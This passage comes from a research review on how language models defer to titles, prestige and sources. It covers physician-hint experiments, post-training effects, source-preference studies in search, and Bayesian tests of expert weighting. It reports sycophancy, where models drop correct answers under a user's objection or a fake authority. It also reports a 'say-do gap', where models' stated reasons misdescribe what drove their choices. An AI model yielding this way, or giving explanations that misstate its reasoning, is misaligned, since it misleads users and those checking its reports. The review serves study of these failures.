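Titles and formal writing are both signs of authority. *Sounding vs. Being an Expert* (Maraia, Zanzotto and Ranaldi, 2026) varied stated expertise and writing style separately, using questions about common misconceptions in English and several varieties of Spanish and Portuguese. In some open models, a sophisticated style produced more deference than stated expertise. The amount of deference also differed between varieties of the same language. But each family of models was weak on much the same subjects in every language, which suggests that these weaknesses come from their training.

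*Who Endorsed It?* provides some evidence that models represent writing style and titles in a similar way. The researchers wrote correct answers in the style of a professor and of a high-school student, without mentioning either, and calculated the direction between them in a model's activations. Subtracting this direction reduced the influence of a physician's title on the model's answers. However, the professor-style answers were also more precise. One described gene editing as making exact breaks in DNA, while the student-style answer compared it to find-and-replace in a word processor. The direction may therefore partly represent detail, which is a better reason to trust an answer than formality.

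Deleting the professor's title from an article may not make a model impartial. The model could still favour the professor if the professor writes like an academic and the forecaster writes like a blogger.

### Where in the network the wrong answer takes over

Joswin and colleagues looked for the point at which a physician's opinion changes a model's answer. They gave medical licensing questions to three models with 8 or 9 billion parameters. Without a hint, the models got about 60 per cent right. With a wrong hint attributed to a physician, Llama-3.1-8B fell to 15 per cent, Qwen3-8B to 29 and Gemma-2-9B to 34.

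Joswin and colleagues used the logit lens, which converts the activations at each layer into the answer the model would give if it stopped there. In the early layers, the hint made no visible difference. The physician's option ranked first from layer 17 onward in Llama, 28 in Gemma and 29 in Qwen. Llama has 32 layers, so its change comes about halfway through, although Joswin and colleagues call these layers late. In Gemma, the same hint from someone of lower rank didn't overtake the correct answer at any layer.

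Joswin and colleagues then trained a probe, a small classifier that reads the correct answer from a model's activations, using prompts without hints. In Gemma, the probe was right more than 90 per cent of the time. On questions where the physician's hint had changed the model's answer, the probe's accuracy dropped to about 5 per cent, below the 25 per cent expected from guessing. They conclude that the hint erases the model's knowledge of the correct answer.

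That conclusion goes further than the evidence. The 5 per cent shows that the hinted answer now appears where the probe learned to find the correct one. A probe trained on prompts *with* hints might find the correct answer somewhere else. One of the paper's examples also suggests that the knowledge is still there. Gemma had to predict the results of a diabetic patient's urine test, and its written reasoning reached the right values both with and without the hint. With the hint, it then chose an option that contradicted those values.

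In another example, the reasoning itself changed. A newborn's nappies smelled of caramel, and Qwen correctly recognised maple syrup urine disease when given no hint. When a physician suggested a treatment for a different disease, Qwen claimed the smell was a sign of that disease. A reader without medical knowledge would have found the explanation convincing. Joswin and colleagues don't report how often each kind of error occurs.

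### Why models defer

A developer first trains a base model to predict the next word in a huge amount of text, then turns it into an assistant through post-training, which uses example answers and people's preferences between answers. Many researchers blame sycophancy on post-training, because people tend to prefer answers that agree with them. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 13 models from five families, from base models to finished assistants.

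They separated how firmly a model holds its answer from how far a claim moves it. The gap is the model's lead for its own answer over the suggested one:

$$\text{gap}=\ln\frac{P(\text{own answer})}{P(\text{suggested answer})}$$

The push is how much adding the claim to the prompt shrinks the gap. The model can switch to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the original gap.

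In an invented example, a base model gives the right answer a probability of 60 per cent and a wrong one 20 per cent, a gap of 1.1 in natural log probability. An assistant gives them 98 per cent and 0.5 per cent, a gap of 5.3. If a professor endorses the wrong answer and this narrows the gap by 1.5 for the base model and 4 for the assistant, only the base model changes its answer, although the professor influenced the assistant far more. A model can therefore have a low flip rate because it starts out confident, which also makes its wrong answers harder to correct. This may explain some of GPT-5's resistance in PARROT.

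Yao and colleagues found that base models already rank sources, giving more weight to a professor than to a stranger who is almost always wrong. Post-training mostly kept this ranking but changed the size of the differences. In 196 of 200 pairs of claims, the claim with more influence on the base model also had more influence on the finished assistant. Deference to titles thus seems to come from the text the base models were trained on, presumably because professors in that text are right more often than strangers.

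Part of an endorsement's effect has nothing to do with authority. The sentence "One of the listed options is B" endorses nothing, but it had between half and all of the effect of a professor's endorsement, apparently because models are more likely to choose any letter they have just read. *Who Endorsed It?* did not test a neutral sentence like this, so some of the physician's influence there may come from repetition, though repetition can't explain why the physician had more influence than the student.

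When the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", base models mostly kept their answers, while the finished assistants dropped more than half of their low-confidence answers. In one model family, this appeared after training on example answers, before preference training. Post-training therefore seems to make models less likely to follow a claim in the question but more likely to give in to a later objection. PARROT's results are consistent with the greater resistance to claims in the question. In two small Qwen3.5 models, post-training cut the follow rate by 13 and 27 percentage points.

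### Corrections and their costs

Corrections that change activations need access to a model's internal workings, so researchers have tested them only on open models. The models in *Who Endorsed It?* and in Kumar and Chopra's experiments had at most 32 billion parameters, and the three in Joswin and colleagues' study had at most 9 billion. Yao and colleagues worked mainly with models of 7 or 8 billion but repeated some measurements on models of up to 72 billion. It isn't known whether these corrections would work in the largest commercial models.

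Of the proposed corrections, Kumar and Chopra's is the most thoroughly tested. They calculated a general authority direction from prompts in which a source endorsed right or wrong answers, then removed it. On trivia, this reduced how often Qwen3.5 followed a wrong source from 43 to 5 per cent. The rate fell less in the other models, from 83 to 53 per cent in OLMo-2, 83 to 64 in OLMo-3.1 and 60 to 44 in GPT-OSS, and it barely changed in Gemma-4. They also tried a standard method for reducing sycophancy on three models, where it lowered deference to wrong sources by only 3 to 17 percentage points.

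They found no loss of accuracy on 300 general-knowledge and reasoning questions and 200 mathematics problems, but tests this small could have missed losses of 6 to 14 points. They didn't test whether the corrected models still learn from *correct* sources. Losing that ability would be the most important side effect, since a model that ignores every source would pass all their tests but be useless for research. The results on a second set of questions, about everyday physical tasks, are also uncertain. In the main results, GPT-OSS followed a wrong source 73 per cent of the time after the correction, but in a separate set of runs in the appendix it did so only 7 per cent of the time.

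In *Who Endorsed It?*, subtracting the direction based on writing style moved accuracy back toward what it was when the prompt had no hint. The paper shows this only in a chart and doesn't measure how the subtraction affects other tasks.

Joswin and colleagues doubt that any single direction can work as a remedy. They measured how a physician's hint changes a model's activations on a question. When they added that change to the activations on the same question without the hint, the model switched to the wrong answer 63 to 82 per cent of the time. Adding the average change over all questions switched the answer at most 7 per cent of the time, no better than a random direction. In Kumar and Chopra's study, however, an average direction flipped 16 to 59 per cent of correct trivia answers in four models. The studies used different models, questions and layers, so it is hard to say which difference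 explains the disagreement. Joswin and colleagues also examined written reasoning as a remedy, but it only sometimes recovered the right answer.

Christophe and colleagues tried a much simpler change, moving the expert's role from the user's message to the system prompt, where a developer gives a model its standing instructions. The system prompt read "You are an assistant to a medical expert", and the user only suggested an answer. GPT-5.2's score fell from 0.17 to 0.03, DeepSeek V3.1's from 0.27 to 0.10, and Mistral Large 3's from 0.31 to 0.13. The change adds no running costs, but it works only if the developer knows in advance who the user is, and it doesn't address titles in web pages. Christophe and colleagues see the result mainly as a warning, because a model's medical accuracy shouldn't depend on where in the prompt a doctor is introduced.

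PARROT, Maraia and colleagues, and Yao and colleagues measure deference but don't test ways to correct it. Yao and colleagues' results do, however, count against having the model commit to an answer before it hears anyone else's. Of the questions they had got right, the post-trained models switched answers on 12 to 52 per cent when the user wrote "I think the answer is" and a wrong option alongside the question, and on 61 to 100 per cent when the user wrote this after the model had answered.

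## Whom models choose to cite and recommend

Before a model can believe the professor or the forecaster, it has to select them from everyone who writes about batteries. A search for sodium-ion prices may return dozens of pages, and the answer will mention three or four. The endorsement experiments measured how often models accepted a claim they were given. Other researchers study how models select sources, often by keeping a paper or web page the same and changing only where it seems to come from.

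### The same papers with different reputations

In *Authority Bias in Conversational Search Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation* (2026), Jinadu, Ghazvinian and colleagues gave models 250 research questions in computer science, each with ten real papers, and asked which paper best addressed the question. The models saw each paper's title, abstract, venue (the journal or conference that published it) and citation count, along with its authors' h-indices and affiliations. The researchers then asked again with the titles and abstracts unchanged. In one version, they swapped the metadata of highly regarded papers with that of obscure ones. In another, they inflated the metadata of middling papers, for example by adding an elite university and three to five times as many citations.

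Eight models gave 17,898 usable answers. Compared with the original lists, the swap changed 39.2 per cent of recommendations and the inflation changed 21.7 per cent.

Some of these changes were probably random. Jinadu and colleagues used each model's default settings, which allow different answers to the same question, and they don't report how often the recommendation changed when the list didn't. The change in each group's total share of recommendations is a safer measure, because rerunning an unchanged list should leave those shares about the same. The three top papers in each list received 52.1 per cent of recommendations with their real metadata and 32.5 per cent after the swap, barely more than the 30 per cent expected by chance. The metadata therefore determined at least about a fifth of the recommendations.

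Inflating the prestige of middling papers had a much weaker effect than taking prestige away from top ones. Of the recommendations that inflation changed, 68.2 per cent moved to a paper with a higher authority score, a weighted sum of the prestige signals. But the share of recommendations going to the middling group, which contained the inflated papers, rose only from 20.8 to 22.8 per cent. This was a net gain of about 120 recommendations, although 1,288 had changed. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose inflated papers slightly less often than chance. After the swap, only 40.9 per cent of the changes moved to a higher-scoring paper, which Jinadu and colleagues attribute to the swap scrambling the whole list.

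The models differed a lot. The last column shows what happened to the swap's effect when the model was asked to disregard fame, institutions, h-indices and citations.

| Model | Changed by swap | Changed by inflation | Effect of the request on the swap rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 22.4% | 12.4% | +4.8 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 24.8% | 11.6% | +2.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 26.9% | 15.5% | +4.4 |
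| Gemma 2 9B | 33.2% | 14.0% | −12.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 41.9% | 35.4% | −6.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 49.7% | 22.0% | +2.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 51.6% | 28.8% | −5.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.2% | 35.2% | −8.4 |

The three leading commercial models changed their recommendations least after the swap. GPT-4o mini, a smaller commercial model, changed 37.6 per cent of its recommendations, so the advantage seems to belong to the leading models, not to commercial models in general. Some of the advantage may reflect less randomness in the leading models' answers.

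To find out which signals mattered, Jinadu and colleagues gave three of the small open models ten copies of one paper, each with different metadata. They used logistic regression to estimate how much each signal changed the odds of a recommendation, then turned the results into weights that add up to 1. Venue had a weight of 0.35, the authors' median h-index 0.29, their highest h-index 0.19, citations 0.14 and affiliation 0.03.

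The weights show only each signal's share of their joint influence, which was modest. A venue one standard deviation more prestigious multiplied a paper's odds of being chosen by e^0.216, or about 1.24, which would raise a 10 per cent chance to about 12 per cent. The weights also come from models with at most 9 billion parameters and may not hold for the leading models.

### A university's name in peer review

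The near-zero weight for affiliation seems to conflict with research on peer review. In *Prestige over merit*, Howell, Wang and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o mini act as editor and reviewer for ten published papers. They varied the name and university of an invented author, using Harvard, Stanford and two little-known public universities in the same states. Across 402,500 responses, the university mattered more than the author's gender or race.

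The effect was small, though. When the author came from a little-known university, the editor's quality score was about 1 per cent lower and the reviewer's about 0.6 per cent lower. The rate at which reviewers recommended rejection rose from 6.7 to 7.2 per cent, but the difference is not statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. Vernon Smith's name had a far larger effect on human reviewers, but that experiment varied the author's fame, not the university. Howell and colleagues had no human reviewers assess their ten papers, so they can't say whether an author's university affects the model's judgements more or less than it affects people's.

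Both findings can be right. The university may add little when a model already has the venue and the authors' h-indices, whereas Howell and colleagues' model had no other sign of the author's standing. A model given a news article about the battery professor is in a similar position, because the article will probably include the university but not the h-index.

### Asking a model to ignore prestige

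Jinadu and colleagues ran every test with a neutral prompt and two prompts meant to reduce bias. The mild one was the request in the table above. In the strong one, they told the model to ignore all signs of prestige, including venues, and to judge only the abstract.

| Prompt | Explanations that mention authority | Recommendations that the swap changed |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 31.6% | 44.2% |
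| Mild | 13.4% | 41.9% |
| Strong | 7.6% | 31.4% |

The strong prompt cut mentions of authority by 76 per cent but the swap's effect by only 29 per cent. Jinadu and colleagues call this difference the *say-do gap*. They suggest that training affects a model's wording more than its selections, though they didn't test this.

Part of the gap has simpler explanations. Both prompts also included an instruction to justify the choice on technical grounds alone, which a model could follow just by leaving prestige out of its explanation. The mild prompt didn't mention venues, which had the largest weight in the pilot. A prompt also can't stop random changes unless it makes the model more consistent.

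Randomness can't explain the whole gap. With the neutral prompt, inflation changed 21.8 per cent of recommendations, which is roughly the most that randomness could account for. If we subtract that from both swap rates, the effect falls from 22.4 points to 9.6 with the strong prompt, a 57 per cent reduction that is smaller than the fall in mentions. With the strong prompt, inflation still changed 21.0 per cent of recommendations. Jinadu and colleagues conclude that prompts don't protect models against inflated metadata, but we would see the same result if most of those changes were random.

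The explanations were also a poor guide to which signals mattered. Citations and general talk of impact made up about two-thirds of the mentions of authority, and venues less than 3 per cent. The swap affected GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 about equally, but GPT-5.4 mentioned authority in 8 per cent of its explanations and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 18 per cent, so someone who read only the explanations would have thought GPT-5.4 much more impartial.

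The mild prompt may even have backfired in the three leading models, where the swap's effect rose by 3.9 points on average. The increase is statistically significant for the three together but not for any one of them. A developer who adds a line about ignoring prestige should check the model's choices before trusting its explanations.

Asking a model directly which sources it trusts is not much better. Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, had 12 models compare news outlets, publication venues and shops by name. They then had the models choose between paired articles with the same meaning but different sources. The agreement between the two rankings varied widely across models and types of source. GPT-4.1 Mini, for example, seemed to favour outlets with fewer followers on X when asked directly, but gave more weight to higher follower counts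 when it chose between articles. Telling models to disregard the source was largely ineffective here too.

### Naming papers and people from memory

All these experiments gave the model candidates to choose from. When a model answers without a search, it has to recall them, and it recalls famous papers best. For *How Deep Do Large Language Models Internalize Scientific Literature and Citation Practices?* (2025), Algaba, Holst and colleagues gave GPT-4o the titles, authors and abstracts of 10,000 papers and asked it to suggest references for each. Only about 43 per cent of its nearly 275,000 references matched a real publication. Of the matching references, about 90 per cent were among the top 10 per cent most cited in their field and year. More than 60 per cent were in the top 1 per cent, over twice the rate for the papers' own references.

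Algaba and colleagues found that GPT-4o's real suggestions had more citations than an equal number of the most-cited references in each original paper. They added this comparison because any reference GPT-4o reproduces correctly is likely to be well known, which might have made their other comparison unfair.

Tian, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets Recommended?*, seem to contradict this. They asked three older models for 50 important papers in each of four areas of AI and compared the answers with a list of 50 they had chosen themselves. Claude did best, but only 20 per cent of its suggestions counted as correct. They write in the abstract that models tend to recommend highly cited papers, but they reject that hypothesis in the results, because the recommended papers had fewer citations on average than those on the list.

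The list Tian and colleagues used explains much of the disagreement. They chose its papers partly by citation count, so most were already famous. They also treated any suggestion with fewer than 100 citations as false. GPT-4o could easily suggest papers that are more famous than those in an ordinary reference list but less famous than those in a list of classics, so the study is weak evidence against Algaba and colleagues' finding.

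Letting a model search the web doesn't necessarily widen the range of people it recommends. Espín-Noboa and Méndez (2026), in *Whose Name Comes Up?*, had 22 models recommend physicists twice a day for a month and checked the names against the records of the American Physical Society. When they gave two Gemini models web search, accuracy stayed the same or improved slightly, but the lists became less diverse in gender and ethnicity, and the physicists' careers tended to be slightly more alike. Making a model's answers more random produced different names from much the same groups. Asking for a balanced list increased diversity, but more of the names failed to match a real physicist.

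"Accuracy" here means only that a physicist with the recommended name exists. Espín-Noboa and Méndez also checked whether the recommended physicists had published in the requested field or decade, and the models did worse on this. Even a model that passed both checks could recommend a physicist who is usually wrong.

#### Whether a real source supports the claim

A similar limit applies to references. A citation is useful only if the source exists *and* contains what the model says it does. The test by Algaba and colleagues covers only existence, so it puts a ceiling on support. If about 43 per cent of the references were real, then at most about 43 per cent could have supported a claim. (The true ceiling may be slightly higher, because the matching was strict and probably missed some real papers.)

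A reference's topic doesn't show whether it supports the claim either. Language models are good at producing plausible titles on the right subject. GPT-4o's suggested references were about as close in subject to each paper as the ones its human authors chose, although most of the suggestions matched no record.

Suppose a model writes that sodium-ion batteries will cost a third less by 2030 and cites a real article by the electrochemistry professor. If the article estimates only the cost of the carbon, it doesn't support the claim, even though the author, title and subject all fit. To catch the mistake, someone has to open the article and look for a passage that states the claim with the same quantity, date and conditions. Checking that the link works or that the professor exists would miss it.

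### Governments, newspapers and individuals

When two sources contradict each other, the kind of source affects which one a model follows. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open models pairs of tables that disagreed about one fact, such as an invented person's date of birth. They invented the sources too, so that a model couldn't rely on what it knew about a particular newspaper. They then measured how much labelling the tables with their sources changed the probability of each answer. If a model gave the first table's answer a probability of 50 per cent without labels and 60 per cent with them, it favoured the first source by 10 percentage points.

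Overall, the models ranked government agencies first, then newspapers, then individuals and social media accounts. Eleven of the 13 preferred both agencies and newspapers to either individuals or social media accounts. The models also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers.

An academic title had only a weak effect, which is surprising given how many answers a physician's endorsement changed in the medical experiments. A likely reason is that a physician's training is relevant to a medical question, whereas a doctorate has little to do with knowing when someone was born. If so, models give more weight to a title when it is relevant to the question, as they should. But the studies also used different models and wording, so this is a guess.

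Repetition easily overturned the ranking. When the same social media account's table appeared twice, all 13 models favoured its answer over the government's, with an average shift of 30 points. Two different accounts that agreed had a similar effect if each had its own table, but when Schuster and colleagues put both names above a single table, the models still favoured the government's answer. The models therefore responded mainly to how often the text appeared, and hardly at all to how many accounts supported it.

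Telling the models that repetition shouldn't matter helped, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking. Schuster and colleagues then trained one small model to give the same answer whether or not a table appeared twice. Together with a prompt about credibility, this reduced the effect of repetition by 78 to 79 per cent in two tests. A search tool could also remove duplicates before passing results to the model, though this is harder on the web, where several news sites may reword the same press release.

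### When the favoured source has the worse item

In real searches, sources differ in what they offer as well as in reputation. In *Source Preference in the Wild*, Song, Park and colleagues (2026) had 12 models search the web for products, hotels and research papers, and choose from up to ten results. They compared results that met the same user requirements, as judged by another model that couldn't see the sources, and rotated the lists so that every result appeared in every position. All 12 models favoured some sources and avoided others in each of the three areas. The models mostly agreed on which sources to favour or avoid. For example, most preferred Booking.com, and half avoided Expedia.

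The researchers then compared pairs in which one result met all the requirements that the other met and one more. They counted cases in which a model chose exactly one of the two:

| Source of the worse result | Source of the better result | How often the model chose the worse one |
|---|---|---|
| Favoured | Avoided | 68% |
| Neutral | Neutral | 19% |
| Avoided | Favoured | 2% |

These medians exaggerate the influence of the source's name. Song and colleagues used the same searches to decide which sources a model favoured, so some gap was inevitable. Favoured sites may also have clearer descriptions or other advantages that the list of requirements missed.

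A second experiment avoids both problems. Song and colleagues took two results that met the same requirements and swapped only their source labels. In searches for research papers, models chose the same text 9 to 21 percentage points more often when it carried the favoured label. For shopping, the difference was 19 to 65 points. The label alone therefore affects what models choose, but because the two results were equally good, the experiment doesn't show how often a label makes a model choose a worse one.

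Models seemed to use the source to fill in missing facts. For example, when a product page gave no price, a model might give the reason that the shop is usually cheap. Adding the same suitable price to both products reduced the preference for one shop over the other in all five models tested, by 3 to 28 points. Telling the models that a shop's web address was unrelated to its prices made almost no difference. Similarly, if a model favours the professor because an article omits the forecaster's accuracy, adding the forecaster's scores may reduce that preference more than asking the model to be fair.

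### Prestige as a cheap sign of quality

A model that favours prestigious sources may be using evidence sensibly. Reviewers at a selective conference have read the whole paper, while Jinadu and colleagues' models saw only the abstract. Suppose 60 per cent of papers from a selective venue hold up and 40 per cent of papers from an obscure one do. (Both figures are invented.) A model compares one paper from each, the abstracts look equally good, and exactly one of the papers is sound. The odds that it is the one from the selective venue are

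$$\frac{0.6\times0.6}{0.4\times0.4}=2.25$$

or about 69 per cent. The model should choose that paper, and it should change its choice if someone swaps the venues. If the obscure paper's abstract were three times as likely to come from a sound paper, the odds would fall to 0.75 and the model should choose the obscure paper instead. A sensible reader's recommendations would therefore sometimes change in the swap test too.

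Jinadu and colleagues count every such change as bias, because the user asked for relevance and the model didn't disclose that it was relying on prestige. The complaint about disclosure is fair, particularly since the explanations rarely mentioned venues. But to show that the model relied on prestige too much, the researchers would also need to know which papers were better and how well venue predicts quality.

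Howell and colleagues argue that prestige can't be evidence in their experiment because the manuscripts were identical. That is true of the experiment, but GPT-4o mini had no information that the university was chosen at random, and in ordinary peer review a well-equipped laboratory might make a result somewhat more credible. As with Smith's name, their argument is stronger for anything the model could judge from the manuscript itself. They also reply to the idea that an editor with limited space might reasonably expect more from a famous laboratory, pointing out that their model judged each paper separately and could accept any number.

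Some of the evidence supports the defence. Khan and colleagues found that the models chose articles labelled with the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96 per cent of the time for health topics, but 19 per cent of the time for computer vision. A model that chose only by fame wouldn't make that distinction. There were exceptions, such as a physics and mathematics journal that ranked above a specialised translation conference for papers on computational linguistics.

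Other results are harder to defend. In Jinadu and colleagues' pilot, authors' h-indices had nearly half the total weight, though publication counts and citations are weak evidence of whether a claim is right. Repeating a table adds no evidence. A good reputation is a poor reason to choose an option that clearly fails a requirement another option meets, unless the reputation gives the user information that the requirements leave out.

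Song and colleagues also show how a reasonable shortcut can become unreasonable. They trained three small models to choose the better of two products, each labelled with an invented shop name. One shop had the better product in 80 per cent of the training examples. Afterwards, the models chose that shop 70 to 75 per cent of the time even when both products met the request equally well. When the shop had the better product in half of the training examples, the models chose it about half the time. The same balanced training almost removed an existing preference for Amazon, so developers can correct such a shortcut if they know about it.

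The defence also depends on how long the alternative takes. Starting with the best venues can save a researcher days of reading but saves a model only minutes, so the model has less reason to rely on the judgment of a venue's reviewers. If models keep recommending famous papers, those papers will also gain citations and look even better to later models.

None of these experiments gave a model a track record to weigh against prestige. In the tests by Schuster and colleagues, a forecaster with 200 scored predictions on a personal website would have counted as just another individual and ranked below every newspaper.

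## Testing whether a model weighs experts well

A model that is unsure of its answer should move toward a reliable expert's, so some changes in its choice are correct even when only the source has changed. A good test has to distinguish these changes from mistaken ones. Many tests of deference instead count every such change as a failure, as Jinadu and colleagues did when they swapped papers' metadata.

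### When a model should change its answer

Take a question with two possible answers. The model gives its own answer a probability c, and an expert who is right with probability r on such questions chooses the other answer. If the model is right, the expert has made a mistake, which has probability 1−r. If the model is wrong, the expert is right, which has probability r. Bayes' rule gives the model's new confidence in its own answer:

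$$c'=\frac{c(1-r)}{c(1-r)+(1-c)r}$$

When an expert who is right 80 per cent of the time disagrees with a model on a question with two possible answers, the model should become less confident in its own answer. If it started at 60 per cent, its confidence should fall to 0.12/0.44, or 27 per cent, and it should switch to the expert's answer. A model that started at 95 per cent should fall to 0.19/0.23, or 83 per cent, and keep its own answer. With two options, the model should switch whenever the expert's reliability is higher than its own initial confidence.

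This assumes that the expert's mistakes are unrelated to the model's, and that the model's confidence is accurate. If the model gives 95 per cent confidence on questions it gets right only 70 per cent of the time, its confidence should fall to 37 per cent and it should switch to the expert's answer. An overconfident model can therefore seem right to keep its answer when it should have switched.

If the model answers 100 questions with 60 per cent confidence, then on average it will be right and the expert wrong on 12 of them, and it will be wrong and the expert right on 32. Switching to the expert's answer whenever they disagree would raise its score from 60 to 80. But many tests keep only the questions that the model first answered correctly and then have the expert endorse a wrong answer, which is how Kumar and Chopra calculate their flip rate. Such a test would count the 12 harmful switches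 and leave out the 32 helpful ones, giving a flip rate of 100 per cent even though the model was right to switch whenever they disagreed.

A test in which the expert is always wrong measures how easily someone could mislead the model with a fake title or a page marked "verified", which developers need to know. It doesn't show poor judgement, because the model can't tell that every expert in the test is wrong. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, argue that researchers should judge a change in a model's answer by the support the model had for it at the time, since good evidence sometimes points to a wrong answer.

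A fairer test has the expert endorse the right answer once and a wrong one once for each question. The tester can then work out how the model would do with an expert of any reliability:

$$\text{accuracy}=r\,A_{\text{right}}+(1-r)\,A_{\text{wrong}}$$

where the two A's are the model's accuracy when the expert is right and when the expert is wrong. The physician in *Who Endorsed It?* looks different in this light. The small DeepSeek model scored 92.4 per cent when the physician was right and 18.7 per cent when the physician was wrong, compared with 54.3 per cent alone. If the physician were right 80 per cent of the time, deferring would raise the model's score to 77.7 per cent. It would pay off as long as the physician was right more than about 48 per cent of the time.

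### Measuring changes against Bayes' rule

In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) use Bayes' rule to measure sycophancy. They ask a model how likely an outcome is, how likely a piece of evidence would be if the outcome were true and if it were false, and how likely the outcome is given the evidence. Bayes' rule gives the value the fourth answer should have, based on the first three. If the first three answers are 0.4, 0.6 and 0.2, the fourth should be 0.24/0.36, or about 0.67. The model's Bayesian error is the gap between this value and its actual fourth answer.

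They then add an opinion to the prompt and attribute it to either a named third party or the user. The difference between the two responses shows how much more weight the model gives the opinion when it comes from the user. This difference was positive in all six models for which they report it, ranging from about 0.07 in log-odds for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 1.16 for the smallest Llama. The method needs no answer key, so they could use it on questions such as whether an action is moral or how a negotiation will end.

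The average Bayesian error barely changed when the user gave an opinion, because increases and decreases cancelled out. In GPT-4o mini, the error rose by 0.097 where the model had already overreacted to the evidence and fell by 0.104 where it had underreacted. This pattern is almost automatic, since pushing an estimate upward makes a high one worse and usually makes a low one better. A tester therefore shouldn't treat a small change in average error as proof that a model ignores the user.

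The measure needs to change before we can use it to judge how a model treats experts. Atwell and colleagues' benchmark includes the evidence but gives the added opinion no weight, so a model that moved toward a reliable expert would appear to be making an error. Their method also checks a model only against its own probabilities, so a model that was certain professors are never wrong could still be perfectly consistent.

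Telling the model how reliable the source is solves both problems. Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, did this with multiple-choice questions. If a source picks the right one of four options with probability r, and otherwise picks a wrong one at random, its endorsement should change the log-odds of that option by

$$\ln\frac{3r}{1-r}$$

A source's endorsement should not move a model when the source's stated accuracy is 25 per cent, which is no better than guessing, and should move it away from the endorsed answer when the accuracy is lower. Raising the stated accuracy from 5 to 95 per cent should multiply the odds of the endorsed answer by 361, but on average it multiplied them by about 4.3 in Qwen 3.5 2B and 1.5 in Gemma 4 E2B. Both models moved toward the endorsed answer even when the source was guessing or had a stated accuracy of zero. When a professor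 said that a particular option was wrong, both models moved away from it, so they could use negative information if the prompt stated it plainly.

Those are very small models. Shapira and colleagues found that four much stronger ones, from OpenAI and Anthropic, adopted a wrong answer more often as the source's stated accuracy rose, which is the right response to a more reliable source. They also compared how often models adopted suggestions from the user and from a source the prompt described as trustworthy. Half of the suggestions were correct answers to questions the model had got wrong. Claude Sonnet 5 adopted 78 per cent of the user's suggestions and 98 per cent of the source's, while Claude Opus 5 adopted 21 and 27 per cent. An ordinary sycophancy test would rate Opus 5 far better, but Opus 5 also rejected most of the trustworthy source's suggestions. It may have been more confident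 in its answers, though that confidence was misplaced on the half of these questions it had got wrong.

### Published tests that vary a source's record

Several evaluations from 2026 give a model evidence of how often a source has been right. In *What Counts as Evidence?* (Zhang, Jiang and Lu, 2026), two sources disagree about a fact such as a parcel's location. One was right on 7 of 8 earlier reports and the other on 4 of 8. The researchers swap these records and measure how much more often the model chooses a source when it has the better record. They don't mark either choice as correct. But if the two reports are otherwise equally good, the model should always choose the source with the better record, and the difference should be 100 percentage points.

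| Model | Identified the better record | Effect of swapping the records |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100 points |
| Kimi K2.6 | 100% | 88 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 99% | 33 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0 |

A model can therefore have information about which source has the better record and not use it. This is at least partly fixable, since restating the facts and adding a rule for weighing them raised the effect from below 5 points to about 65 in two other Qwen models of the same size.

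Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026), in *Who Convinced Whom?*, come closest to comparing the influence of credentials and track records. They showed three small open models an argument from another agent, described as either a tenured professor or an ordinary member of the public, with a strong, poor or unknown track record "on questions like this". Changing the record from poor to strong multiplied the odds that a model would prefer the agent's answer to its own by 1.8, 2.4 and 6.7 in the three models. Changing the description from member of the public to professor multiplied the odds by only 1.1, 1.0 and 2.2. A professor with a poor record had less influence than an agent with no description.

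This is more encouraging than the endorsement tests, where the title was often the only information the model had. But the records were already described as "strong" or "poor", so the models didn't have to judge them.

Guan (2026), in *Whom to Trust About the Unseen*, gave models the full log of two villagers' forecasts of a river's level. One villager had been right 18 times out of 20, and the other 10 times out of 20. With a uniform prior for each villager, Bayes' rule puts their chances of being right next time at 19/22 and 11/22, a gap of 36 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3.5-27B came close, with gaps of 38 and 41, while GPT-5's gap was 19 and Llama 3.3's was 16.

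Guan then had the villagers explain local events, for example by blaming goat pens for a summer fever. GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3 gave the better forecaster roughly as much extra weight on these explanations as on river levels. That seems too generous, since someone can be good at predicting water levels and know nothing about fevers. When the villagers blamed spirits instead, the models gave the better forecaster almost no extra weight.

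In *Epistemic Context Learning* (Zhou, Song and colleagues, 2026), models see how other agents did on earlier questions and learn to rely on the agents that did better. A 4-billion-parameter model that did this outperformed a 30-billion-parameter model that had no such history.

None of these tests combines a credential, a counted track record and a change of field, and none covers how the model would describe the source to a reader.

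### A crossed test

The missing test would attach the same claims to eight kinds of source. Each has strong or weak credentials and a good or bad record, and both are in either the relevant field or another one. The questions should be real yes-or-no questions whose outcomes became known after the model's training ended, with web search switched off. Here is a possible prompt, with the parts that vary in brackets:

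> R. Hale is [a professor of battery economics / an office worker with no degree in the subject]. Hale has answered 40 earlier yes-or-no questions about battery prices and was right on [32 / 20]. Hale's answer to the question below is [yes / no]. What is the probability that the answer is yes?

For the other field, the professor teaches sports science and the 40 questions are about football matches. The model should also get each question with no source, to measure its starting confidence, and with a sentence that mentions one of the answers without endorsing it.

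The tester can use the earlier beta calculation to work out how much weight each source deserves. The next table uses the same invented starting values and again counts a record from another field at a quarter of full weight. In it, a chair in sports science counts for nothing on a question about batteries. The last column is for a model that is 60 per cent confident before Hale disagrees.

| Source | Calculated reliability | Model's confidence afterwards |
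|---|---|---|
| Professor, 32 of 40 on batteries | 0.75 | 33% |
| Office worker, 32 of 40 on batteries | 0.72 | 37% |
| Professor, 20 of 40 on batteries | 0.55 | 55% |
| Office worker, 20 of 40 on batteries | 0.52 | 58% |
| Either, 32 of 40 on football | 0.63 | 46% |
| Either, 20 of 40 on football | 0.53 | 57% |

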